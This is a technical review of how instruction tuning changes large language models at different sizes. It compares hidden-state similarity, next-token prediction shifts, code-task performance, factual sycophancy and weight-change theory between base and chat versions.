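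A few very large activations can also hide most of the difference. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 models on the same 5,000 texts in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*. The largest activation in Qwen2.5-7B was 13,248, while the median entry in the same vector was 5. If the other few thousand entries are roughly 5 too, they make up only about 0.1% of the vector's squared length. Tuning could change all of them completely and the cosine for that token would still be about 0.999.

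These peaks vary with model size, so they could create a false trend. In Qwen2.5, they rise from 7,968 at 1.5B to 22,144 at 32B. In Gemma 2, the 2B and 9B models peak at 2,992 and 1,656, but the 27B model reaches 157,696. That alone could make the cosine higher for the 27B model than for the smaller ones. Centering removes a large entry's effect on CKA only if the entry is the same for every input.

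The residual stream vector also gets longer with depth, as *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) confirms. The same percentage change therefore produces a larger absolute distance in later blocks, so absolute distances exaggerate the drift there.

The result also depends on which tokens the researcher uses. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorization, uses the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Other studies average over the whole text, which gives the first token too much influence in some models. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), by Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, the first token's vector is up to 310 times as long as usual in Llama 3.1 8B and 203 times in Mistral 7B, but only 1.5 times in OLMo 2 7B. In a 512-token passage, a vector 310 times as long as each of the others makes up over a third of the combined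 length of all 512.

### How a weight change travels through the blocks

Let δ be the difference between the chat and base residual streams before a block, and F the vector that the block adds to the stream. After the block, the difference is:

δ_new = δ + [F_chat(h_base) − F_base(h_base)] + [F_chat(h_chat) − F_chat(h_base)]

The first bracket is the difference caused by the change in the block's own weights. The second is the block's response to the difference from earlier blocks. This response can amplify that difference or partly cancel it.

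Wang measured this process in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3B by running 100 inputs through the chat model, both with its own blocks and with base blocks in their place. The amplification factor is apparently the size of the difference leaving a block divided by the size of the difference entering it. At both model sizes, the factor spikes at the first block, stays between 0.7 and 2.2 in the interior blocks, and spikes again somewhere in the last two to six blocks.

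Larger weight changes alone don't explain the late spikes, since the changes range only from about 1% to 2% across the blocks of the 3B model. Large activations may contribute. Chen and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 chat models, apparently 1.5B, 7B and 32B, with their base models and found that tuning mainly lowers the activation peaks in late layers.

The spike at the first block, which Wang attributes to differences in the embeddings, may instead come from how Wang set up the comparison. If both versions used the chat model's embeddings, as in Wang's other block replacements, identical vectors would enter the first block, and calculating the factor would mean dividing by zero or by a tiny rounding error.

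The range of 0.7 to 2.2 does not establish Wang's claim that growth through the interior is linear rather than exponential. A steady factor of 1.2 per block is well within that range and would multiply a difference by more than 100 over 26 blocks, while factors alternating above and below 1 could leave it almost unchanged.

The 3B model has the longer unstable stretch near the output, from block 30 to the last block, 35. This doesn't support the idea that larger models dampen the effects of tuning, although the 3B model also has eight more blocks than the 1.5B model. The factor is a rate of growth, so it doesn't show which model's hidden states ended up further from their starting point.

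### Direct comparisons by depth

Zhao and colleagues made the most direct comparison across sizes, using the released base and SFT models of OLMo 2 at 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B, along with Mistral 7B. They averaged the hidden states over each text and computed CKA, cosine similarity and mean shift, the distance between the average base vector and the average SFT vector.

In the 32B model, CKA stays above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then falls to about 0.94 in the last layer. The mean shift is below 1 for most of the network, then rises steeply over the last five layers to more than 12. Part of that rise could reflect the growth in vector length. CKA is unaffected by uniform growth, so its fall is better evidence that late layers arrange inputs differently after SFT.

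Zhao and colleagues report a similar depth pattern at the other sizes, but they state values only for 32B and plot the rest. Their 1B comparison is probably flawed, because they list the main release of OLMo 2 1B as the base model, and Altaf found that its weights are unrelated to those of the SFT model. If they used that release, the 1B curves compare two separately trained networks. Only 7B, 13B and 32B would then be left to show a size trend, and the first two have no published numbers.

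In OLMo 2 13B, layers with larger weight changes tended to have a lower cosine similarity between base and SFT hidden states, with a correlation of −0.79. This doesn't show that each layer's own weight change caused its hidden states to drift, because weight change grows toward the output while the cosine falls, and the two would correlate even without a direct link. Late layers also inherit differences from earlier ones, as the formula for δ shows.

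The differences in the late layers had little effect on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Zhao and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 13B. Swapping the last fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and swapping the first fifth lowered it by 0.1. Both drops are too small to show which layers matter more.

Specific concepts can show a different depth profile from the full vectors. *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, a short forum post about the 7B models, uses multiple-choice questions on behaviors such as sycophancy and power-seeking. For each behavior, the post's author subtracted the hidden states for one answer from those for the other and averaged the differences. The average is a direction that represents the behavior, and the subtraction cancels large activations that both answers share.

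The cosine similarity between the base and chat directions starts near 1, falls, and for some behaviors returns to about 0.9 around layer 11, roughly a third of the way through the network. This early dip could be undetectable in the full vectors if these directions make up only a small part of them. The post covers only one model size, so it can't show whether the dip moves or shrinks in larger models.

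### Scores computed within each model

Several other studies score each model separately and then compare the scores. This can miss drift, because two models with completely different hidden states can have the same score.

Gahtan and colleagues' effective depth summarizes how similar the hidden states at different layers of one model are:

D = L / [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/L) × ρ(k)]

L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers k apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. D is 1 if all layers arrange the inputs identically and L if their arrangements are unrelated. The paper reports D divided by L, computed from averaged hidden states for 10,000 passages of educational web text.

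| Model | Difference between base and chat | Difference between trained and random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | below 0.001 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Gahtan and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning leaves the geometry of the residual stream largely unchanged. But even replacing all the trained weights with random ones changes the score by at most 0.018 in any model they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reported effect of instruction tuning is nearly a fifth of the difference between random and trained weights. (That 0.002 may be an error, since the paper gives 0.047 for both versions, and two numbers that round to the same third decimal cannot differ by that much.)

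Models from different developers can also score almost the same, as OLMo 2 7B (0.0357) and Qwen3.5-9B (0.0358) do. Rotating all of a model's layers doesn't change the score, even if each layer rotates differently.

The averaging method affects the score more than instruction tuning does. Gahtan and colleagues repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B after scaling every token's vector to the same length, which removes the first token's extra influence. By their figures, the score fell from 0.046 to about 0.036. This drop is five times the reported difference between base and chat.

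*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) covers Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B and the Qwen3 series, and finds that instruction tuning has no influence on how layers interact with the residual stream. It has the same limitation, because its cosine similarities compare neighboring layers of one model, or a layer's output with the residual stream it is added to. They show that a chat model builds up its residual stream in much the same way as a base model, but not that the two streams contain the same vectors.

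*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), a study of how models share representations across languages, covers more sizes. It finds only marginal changes in CKA for Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B parameters and for BLOOMZ, an older multilingual family, from 560M to 7.1B. Its CKA scores appear to compare languages within each model.

Even within the BLOOMZ family, the apparent effect of size depends on the score. One of the study's other scores, λ, changes most in the smallest model, rising from 0.21 to 0.84 at 560 million parameters. It rises by only 0.02 to 0.07 at the larger sizes, whose base models already shared representations across languages. Another score, ILO, rises by 0.12 in the smallest model and by 0.09 to 0.15 across all sizes.

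### Attention in LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna

An early comparison across sizes found the largest change in a larger model. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared the attention weights of the original LLaMA base models at 7B and 13B with those of two sets of models trained from them, Alpaca and Vicuna. Attention weights determine how much each token draws from earlier ones. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 machine-written examples, and Vicuna on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.

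The models read sentences from five science articles. For each layer, Gao and colleagues averaged the attention over all heads and compared the base and tuned models' averages. They call their measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the formula they print is a symmetric version of KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal:

D = ½ × Σ [ KL(A_i ‖ B_i) + KL(B_i ‖ A_i) ]

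A_i and B_i are the two models' attention distributions for word i. To decide what counts as a large difference, the researchers used two versions of Vicuna 13B as a reference. Both versions were trained on the same data, but they differ slightly in formatting and in how the training error is computed.

Vicuna 13B differed from its base model by more than this reference, while Vicuna 7B and both Alpaca models differed by less. Larger models therefore do not always move less, since Vicuna 13B moved more than Vicuna 7B. But size alone does not explain the result, because Alpaca 13B stayed below the reference.

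This is weak evidence for the opposite trend too, because it covers only two sizes and the same pair of 13B models is the reference for both. Averaging over heads can also hide changes that cancel out. Gao and colleagues included LLaMA at 30B and 65B in other parts of the study, but no tuned models at those sizes.

Some of the effect also did not show up on plain text. When the researchers put a request to translate or paraphrase before each sentence, attention within the sentence changed in all the models. This change weakened in the deeper layers of LLaMA, the base model, but grew stronger in those of Alpaca and Vicuna. A prefix of random words did not produce the same pattern. The base model was already sensitive to instructions, and tuning extended that sensitivity into layers closer to the output.

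### What a high similarity score can hide

A behavior that matters to users may need only a small, occasional change in the hidden states. Suppose tuning adds a vector to the residual stream at one token, at right angles to it and one-tenth as long. The cosine similarity between the base and tuned states at that token is still 0.995. If this happens at one token in a hundred and nothing else changes, the average cosine similarity is 0.99995.

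Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used a crosscoder to look for features that chat tuning added in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, halfway through the network. A crosscoder is a small network that breaks the activations of both models into a shared list of features, each with one direction in the base model and one in the chat model. If a feature's base direction has almost no length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

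The standard training method produced 3,176 features that seemed specific to the chat model, but many were also present in the base model. Its penalty on the length of directions can shrink a weak base direction to zero, or assign the same information to other features. A different training method largely avoided this problem and still found features specific to the chat model. Some respond to false information or personal questions, and several relate to refusing requests. Activations were larger overall in the chat model. Cosine and CKA would not detect this change if all activations grew by the same factor.

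*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) translates the average difference between two models' activations into related words and tests whether adding it steers the model's output. In its comparisons of base and chat models, neither test gave results clearly above the baseline for Llama 3.2 1B or Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3-1.7B passed only the related-words test. In these models, chat tuning may spread its effects over many features that a single average cannot capture.

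Reinforcement learning can also replace some of the active features. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks one model with a fixed set of features. The overlap between the active features before and after training, which is 1 when the sets are identical, fell to 0.716. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 and 0.060 at layer 27. Like the OLMo 2 results, this suggests larger changes near the output, although it covers only one training method and one model size.

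### Sizes that nobody appears to have measured

No one appears to have published layer-by-layer cosine similarity, relative distance or CKA between base and chat models at several sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 or Qwen3. The comparison of concept directions in Llama 2 covers only the 7B model, not 13B or 70B. The crosscoder study covers one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and no equivalent exists for the 9B and 27B models. The only direct similarity scores above 8B are for OLMo 2 models that had been through SFT but not preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

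Filling these gaps would require running both models, but not at the same time. A researcher could save the base model's hidden states for a few hundred texts, then run the same tokens through the chat model and compare. Doing this for Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B, with and without the chat template and the first token, would test whether the hidden states move less in larger models and how much the result depends on the template and first token.

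## How far the next-word predictions move

At most positions in a chat model's answer, its base model would have picked the same next token. Only one study appears to have tuned several sizes of one family with a single recipe and compared their predictions, and it found that predictions shifted less in the larger models. But it plots that result without giving numbers, and tests on particular tasks have found both smaller and larger shifts in larger models.

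### Sorting tokens by base rank

Lin and colleagues introduced the usual method in December 2023:

1. The chat model answers a prompt, always picking its most probable next token.
2. At each position, the base model reads the prompt and the chat model's answer so far, then ranks every possible next token by probability.
3. The base rank is the place that the chat model's token holds in that ranking. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is higher.

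Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the chat model answers "Sure! The capital is Paris." With invented base ranks, the seven tokens might sort like this:

| Chat model's token | Base model's first choice | Base rank | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | The | 40 | shifted |
| ! | , | 2 | marginal |
| The | The | 1 | unshifted |
| capital | capital | 1 | unshifted |
| is | of | 3 | marginal |
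| Paris | Paris | 1 | unshifted |
| . | . | 1 | unshifted |

Four of the seven positions are unshifted. Six of the seven base ranks are 3 or lower, but the average is 7 because a single surprising word can raise an average sharply.

The base model ranks "Paris" first after reading "Sure! The capital is". Without those words, it might have repeated the question. The method therefore tests whether the base model would continue the chat model's answer the same way, which is easier than writing an answer on its own.

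For Llama 2 7B, Lin and colleagues classed 77.7% of positions as unshifted, 14.5% as marginal and 7.8% as shifted. They also compared three 7B pairs: Llama 2 with its chat model, Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with its chat model. Only 5% to 7% of positions were shifted in these pairs, and many of the shifted words were the same across pairs. Because all three pairs are the same size, this comparison cannot show a trend with model size.

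*The Imitation Game* (2026), a later study of code-based reasoning data, found similar shares after SFT, with 78.9% of positions unshifted and 5.5% shifted. Reinforcement learning shifted far fewer positions.

The shift shrinks as the answer goes on. In Lin and colleagues' data, the average rank of the chat model's token in the base model's predictions drops below 5 after about five tokens, and the probability the base model gives that token can come close to 1 by the end. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also found that mismatches between a base model and its chat model become rarer along the answer. The growing context probably explains much of this. By the tenth token, it includes the start of a polite, well-organized answer, and the most likely continuation is in the same style.

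The two models can agree at most positions and still write different answers. If matches were independent, a 77.7% chance of a match at each position would give only an 8% chance of ten matches in a row. Long matching runs are more common than that because mismatches cluster near the start, but an early mismatch can change the rest of the answer.

### What base rank misses

Base rank does not measure how confident the two models are. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the base model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both models rank the first token highest, so the position is unshifted, even though the chat model is much more confident.

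KL divergence picks up this difference. For two distributions P and Q over the next token, it is:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × log [ P(token) / Q(token) ]

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.33 bits from chat to base and 0.45 bits from base to chat. The two directions differ because each weights the tokens by a different model's probabilities, so a study needs to state which one it uses.

KL divergence can also become very large at a few positions where one model gives a token almost no probability. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence for this reason. This measure compares each model's distribution with the average of the two and takes the mean of the results, which always lies between 0 and 1 bit. In the example it is 0.09 bits. It also works when a researcher has saved only each model's most probable tokens, whereas KL divergence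 is undefined if a token is missing from one of the lists.

### When the base model is unsure

Base and chat models disagree most often where the base model gives no token a high probability. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) repeated the base-rank comparison on Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B, with 200 prompts from each of three tasks. On GSM8K problems, the Llama 2 70B base and chat models disagreed at over 90% of the positions where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.1.

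A cutoff of 0.5 caught more than 80% of the shifted positions, although only 11% of all positions fell below it. Shifted positions therefore make up at most about 14% of the answer (11% divided by 0.8). Lin and colleagues found 7.8% at 7B, which is within this limit, but they used different prompts, and the share at 70B could be larger or smaller.

Larger base models generally predict text better, so they tend to give the next token a higher probability. That higher confidence could make agreement between the base and tuned models rise with size, even if tuning did exactly the same thing to every model.

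For example, suppose tuning makes a stylistic word ten times as likely relative to the base model's favorite token, in a small model and a large one:

| | Favorite, base | Stylistic word, base | Odds of stylistic word to favorite, base | Odds after tuning | Top choice after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 5 | stylistic word |
| Large model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.6 | favorite |

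Tuning shifted both models' next-word predictions equally, but only the small model's top prediction changed. Counting matching tokens would therefore suggest that tuning had less effect on the large model.

This explanation is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could group positions by the base model's top probability, as Fei and colleagues did, and compare the disagreement rate within each group at 7B and 70B. If the rates were the same, greater confidence alone would explain any difference in overall agreement.

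A related measure shows how much tuning itself raises confidence. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, calculated a branching factor, which is the number of equally likely next tokens that would make a model as uncertain as it is on average:

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

Tuning typically lowered the branching factor two- to fivefold, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that tuning mainly steers the model toward opening words such as "Sure", after which the base model would also be predictable. In support, they found that giving a base model a short opening in the chat model's style also lowered its branching factor.

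Their experiments include Llama models at 8B or 13B and at 70B. But they calculate the branching factor on text each model generated itself, so it does not measure how confident a base model's next-word predictions are on its chat model's answer, which is what the hypothesis is about.

### Can a small chat model supply the missing words?

Fei and colleagues also tested whether small and large chat models learn the same words. At the shifted positions of each large pair, they checked whether the large chat model's choice was among the small chat model's top three. On open-ended prompts, this was true 70% of the time for Llama 2 (7B and 70B), 60% for Gemma 2 (2B and 27B) and 47% for OLMo (1B and 7B).

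They then let a large base model write the answer, but inserted a word from the small chat model whenever the base model's top probability fell below 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the family. The table gives average scores on eleven standard benchmarks:

| Family | Large base | Small chat | Large chat | Large base with small chat's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
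| Gemma 2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

About one word in ten came from the small model, which was enough to bring the large base model's scores close to or slightly above the large chat model's. Much of the gain probably came from getting the base model to answer the question at all. Without help, Gemma 2 27B scored only 6.7% on GSM8K, more because it failed to follow the instruction than because its arithmetic was poor.

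In further tests with Gemma 2, a larger chat model hardly helped, while a larger base model helped a lot. This suggests that tuning adds much the same thing to small and large models on these tasks, but it does not show that tuning shifts the large model's predictions less.

### Comparing sizes within a family

The most direct evidence on size comes from Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*. They tuned Llama 2 base models themselves instead of using released chat models, and kept the learning rate and number of passes the same at every size. Their datasets ranged from about 1,000 to 326,000 examples. They measured KL divergence, base rank and the base model's probability for the chosen token on 800 prompts.

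Ghosh and colleagues found that instruction tuning shifted the next-word predictions of larger models less, both when they trained all the weights and when they used LoRA. Because they used the same recipe for each size, this is better evidence for an effect of size than any comparison of released models.

The values appear only in a plot, and only some of the experiments included the 70B model, so the trend may be based mainly on the 7B and 13B models. Even at the same learning rate, training can change the weights of different models by different relative amounts. The result also does not rule out the confidence explanation, because all three measures depend on the base model's initial confidence.

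Two recent studies also found the largest shifts in small models, but neither measured the same thing. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) counted how often each token appeared in the answers of chat models that were further trained on clinical text. The smallest models' counts moved furthest from their starting point. These counts ignore each token's context, and the training was not instruction tuning.

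*Compressed code* (2026) measured the probability that Qwen2.5 models give to programming keywords. The sharpest drop it describes is in a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, from 0.121 in the base model to 0.0003 in the chat model. The chat model may give more probability to opening with an explanation or a formatting mark, so part of the drop could reflect a change of format rather than a loss of programming ability.

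### A request where larger models shift more

The pattern reverses when the prompt has no correct answer. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 15 pairs of models for a random whole number between 1 and 30 and calculated the exact probability of every answer. The measure is the total variation distance from a uniform distribution, which gives each number a probability of 1/30:

distance = ½ × Σ | P(n) − 1/30 |

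It is 0 if all the numbers are equally likely and 0.967 if the model always gives the same one. Tuning raised it in all 15 pairs. Grouped by family, the distances are:

| Family | Distance from uniform, base → chat |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 0.360 → 0.626; 1.5B: 0.498 → 0.739; 3B: 0.235 → 0.910; 7B: 0.110 → 0.784 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 0.225 → 0.504; 1.7B: 0.445 → 0.960; 4B: 0.196 → 0.946; 8B: 0.475 → 0.924 |
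| Llama 3.2 and 3.1 | 1B: 0.276 → 0.645; 3B: 0.079 → 0.561; 8B: 0.107 → 0.623 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 0.178 → 0.964; 4B: 0.135 → 0.966 |

In every family, the distance from uniform rose more in the largest model than in the smallest. This rise does not measure the distance between the base and chat models, which can be equally far from uniform and still favor different numbers. But the figures are enough to settle the question for Qwen3.

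Tuning shifted the smallest Qwen3 model, the 0.6B, least. The distance between two distributions cannot exceed the sum of their distances from a third, so the 0.6B model's distributions before and after tuning are at most 0.225 + 0.504 = 0.729 apart. In the 8B model, tuning raised the probability of the number 17 from 0.199 to 0.957, so the two distributions are at least 0.758 apart. The same calculation gives minimum distances of 0.815 for the 1.7B model and 0.911 for the 4B model.

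Ansari does not interpret the results by size, because the models also differ in training data, architecture and recipe. The prompts differed too. Those for the base models contained two worked examples, while those for the chat models used their usual template with the start of an answer filled in. The result still fits the confidence hypothesis, but one prompt is not enough to establish it. There is no reason to expect a better base model to be more confident about a random number, and the predictions of the Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B base models were close to uniform. The larger base models were not more confident, and the shift did not shrink with size.

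### The choice of test text

The comparisons by base rank use text that the chat model wrote. On other text, the same kind of tuning can appear to change the predictions much more. Qwen3-0.6B's perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 18.1 to 50.1, an increase in loss of 1.02 nats per token. On average, the chat model gave the actual next token about 2.8 times less probability. Altaf attributes the rise to chat models no longer predicting plain web text well.

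In Wang's blending experiments, the corresponding rise was only 0.04 to 0.09 nats for four model pairs between 1.5B and 8B parameters. But the gap cannot be attributed to size, because Qwen3-0.6B comes from a different family with a different training recipe, and Wang's comparison left out changes to the embeddings and output head.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared 66 fine-tuned models with the models they came from, using 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. The median KL divergence was 0.40 bits per byte. Randomly chosen models of the same type were 0.95 apart, and models of any type were 2.2 apart.

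These numbers are easy to misread, because the method does not compare predictions token by token. It takes the logarithm of the probability that each model gives to a whole passage, and estimates:

KL ≈ ½ × variance over passages of [ log P_tuned(passage) − log P_base(passage) ]

The passages average 972 bytes, so 0.40 bits per byte corresponds to a standard deviation of about 33 bits per passage. An average passage carries around 690 bits of information by the paper's estimate. The difference between the two models' scores therefore varies from passage to passage by about 5% of a passage's information, which sounds much smaller than 0.40 bits per byte.

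The formula uses the variance, so it also leaves out any loss that is the same on every passage. If tuning made a model worse at predicting all 10,000 passages by the same amount, the estimate would be zero. The estimate could therefore leave out part of a general rise in perplexity like the one Altaf found.

Storing a model's weights in 8 bits moved its next-word predictions by a median of 0.44, slightly more than the 0.40 for fine-tuning. Kishino and colleagues got consistent results with different random passages from the Pile, but they did not test other kinds of text, such as conversations. They also do not break down the 66 pairs by size.

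### Code tasks

Differences in predictions matter to users when they change what a model can do. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat versions of two families of programming models. In some tasks, the models had to fill in a missing piece in the middle of a program (infilling), and in others they had to write the rest of a function (completion).

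McNemar's test compares two models using only the problems that one solves and the other does not. By this test, the difference between DeepSeek-Coder's base and chat models lost statistical significance as size increased, and at 33B it was significant on only one of five benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the difference remained significant on all five at 7B, 14B and 32B.

A significant result only means that one model solved clearly more of the disputed problems than the other. The total number of disputed problems says more about how often their behavior differs. As a share of all problems, Chang and colleagues' counts give:

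| Model | ClassEval infilling | ClassEval completion | SAFIM infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 12% | 27% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 7% | 19% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 5% | 9% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 13% | 23% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 10% | 28% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 7% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 8% | 22% | 20% |

The table leaves out two benchmarks, HumanEval Infilling and BigCodeBench, because some of their counts for DeepSeek-Coder contradict the accuracy scores in the same paper. For the 1.3B model on HumanEval Infilling, for example, accuracy drops from 62% to 24% after tuning, but the counts show the chat model solving more problems than the base model.

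On ClassEval infilling, larger instruction-tuned models behave more like their base models in both the DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder families. On SAFIM, which covers four programming languages, both families lose more accuracy after tuning at larger sizes. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 47% to 27% at 1.3B and from 64% to 11% at 33B. Qwen2.5-Coder lost almost nothing at 1.5B and 12 percentage points at 32B.

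Some of these losses may come from the format of the answers. Infilling uses special tokens to mark the gap, and tuning on conversations can lead a model to write extra text around its code. Chang and colleagues cleaned up the outputs but could not guarantee that they caught every formatting problem. A larger base model also starts with a higher score, so its score has more room to fall.

### Standing by a correct answer

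*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tests whether models abandon a correct answer under social pressure. It uses questions with one true and one false option, then adds a statement favoring the false one, such as an expert's opinion. The 23 pairs of base and chat models range from 0.3B to 32B parameters.

Each model's score is how often it switched to the false answer under the type of pressure that worked best on it. Tuning made 17 of the 23 models more resistant. Five of the six exceptions have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth is Qwen3-14B. Above 7 billion parameters, the benefit was consistent enough to be statistically significant.

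Below 7B, tuning typically raised the switching rate by 42 percentage points when it made a model worse and lowered it by 9 points when it helped. Tuning can therefore change a small model's behavior a lot, but in a less predictable direction.

De Marez and colleagues also measured the truth margin, which is how strongly a model prefers the true answer before any pressure:

margin = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

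On questions where both the base and chat models preferred the true answer, tuning raised the margin by a median of 10.75, which multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 47,000. Comparing only the models' top choices would have shown no change.

The gap between base and chat models on this measure appears to widen with size. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the margin typically grew by 2.9 in base models and by 7.7 in chat models. Part of the gap arises because chat models are more confident in general, with margins spread 3.9 times as widely as those of base models. After De Marez and colleagues adjusted for this spread, tuning still raised the margin by 1.1 standard deviations, but they no longer detected an effect of tuning on how far pressure moved the models overall.

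## Training recipe or model size: what explains the differences

The training recipe explains most of the variation measured so far. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, SFT has changed the weights by 0.6% to 29%, a much wider range than the one across sizes within any family. There are reasonable arguments that larger models need smaller adjustments, but only indirect evidence.

### Fewer adjustable numbers in larger models

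One argument for size is that fine-tuning a larger model seems to require adjusting fewer numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, froze a model's pretrained weights θ₀ and trained only a short list z of d numbers. A fixed random map P turns those few numbers into a change to every weight:

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

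The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that gives 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 85%, for example, the target is 76.5%.

The table shows results for two older model families, BERT and RoBERTa. The MRPC task is to determine whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QQP is the same task for two questions. The "scaled" version of the method also learns how strongly to change each layer.

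| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, scaled | QQP, plain | QQP, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The larger model needs fewer numbers in seven of the eight comparisons, all except BERT on MRPC with the plain method. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same general trend across many other pretrained models. They note that the ideal experiment would pretrain one design at many sizes. They lacked the resources for this, so their models also differ in how they were pretrained.

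*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports a similar trend in recent models, with larger ones needing fewer trained parameters to get within 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Other factors also matter, since Llama responded less than Qwen to very small updates. The paper also notes that larger models contain many more adapter modules, which could account for some of the differences between sizes.

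These results don't predict relative weight change, because intrinsic dimension counts directions, not distance. A single adjustable number can move the weights by 1% or by 100%. Developers also train all the weights of a chat model, and nothing forces that training to use few directions. Altaf found that in each released update, 91% to 99% of the possible directions were at least 1% as strong as the strongest one. The tasks differ too, since choosing between two labels is much simpler than answering open-ended requests.

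### Wide networks can learn with small weight changes

A second argument comes from the theory of wide networks. Each output of a wide layer sums contributions from many weights, so a small change to each weight can have a large combined effect.

In theory, a very wide network can learn while its weights and internal representations barely change, which is called the neural tangent regime. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, show how to avoid this regime so that hidden vectors keep changing in proportion to their size. The spectral norm (largest singular value) of each weight matrix and of its updates should be proportional to √(outputs/inputs), so for square matrices it stays constant as the network gets wider.

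Relative weight change can still shrink with width under this condition. Take a square matrix of width n with random entries of typical size 1/√n. Its spectral norm is about 2 at any large width, but its Frobenius norm is √n. A gradient update from a single example has only one direction, so its Frobenius and spectral norms are the same number, s. The relative weight change is therefore:

e = s / √n

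If s is 1, the relative weight change is 3.1% at a width of 1,024 and 1.6% at a width of 4,096. Both updates can move the hidden vectors equally far, so a smaller relative weight change in a larger model would not mean that training had changed its activations less.

The calculation depends on a contrast between updates with few directions and weights with many. Real chat models often lack that contrast. Qi and colleagues report the average stable rank of the pretrained matrices and of the SFT updates:

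| Model | Pretrained weights | SFT update | Relative weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, light SFT | 177 | 11 | 0.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 181 | 20 | 3.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 141 | 156 | 7.3% |
| MiMo 7B | 179 | 382 | 18.9% |

The theory fits the first two rows fairly well. In OLMo 2, the update is spread over about as many directions as the weights, and in MiMo, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, over twice as many. The pretrained weights don't match the theory's starting point either. A random square matrix of width 4,096 would have a stable rank of about 1,000, several times higher than any of these.

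Yang and colleagues also vary only the width. In real model families, depth usually varies too, and sometimes so do the amount and method of pretraining. The theory gives a rule for adjusting learning rates as width grows, but developers may not follow it.

### The same weight change at 0.5B and 7B

A larger model might also need a smaller weight change if each unit of change had more effect. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measures this with leverage, which is how much more a weight change shifts the next-token predictions than a random change of the same size. The paper measures both shifts in KL divergence, using a calculation that is accurate for small changes.

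Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B with the same recipe and compared them at equal relative weight change. Leverage was 4 to 6 times as high in the 7B model for SFT, and 1.1 to 2.7 times as high for DPO. If random changes had the same effect at both sizes, the 7B model would need at most half as much relative weight change as the 0.5B model to get the same shift from SFT, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small weight change.

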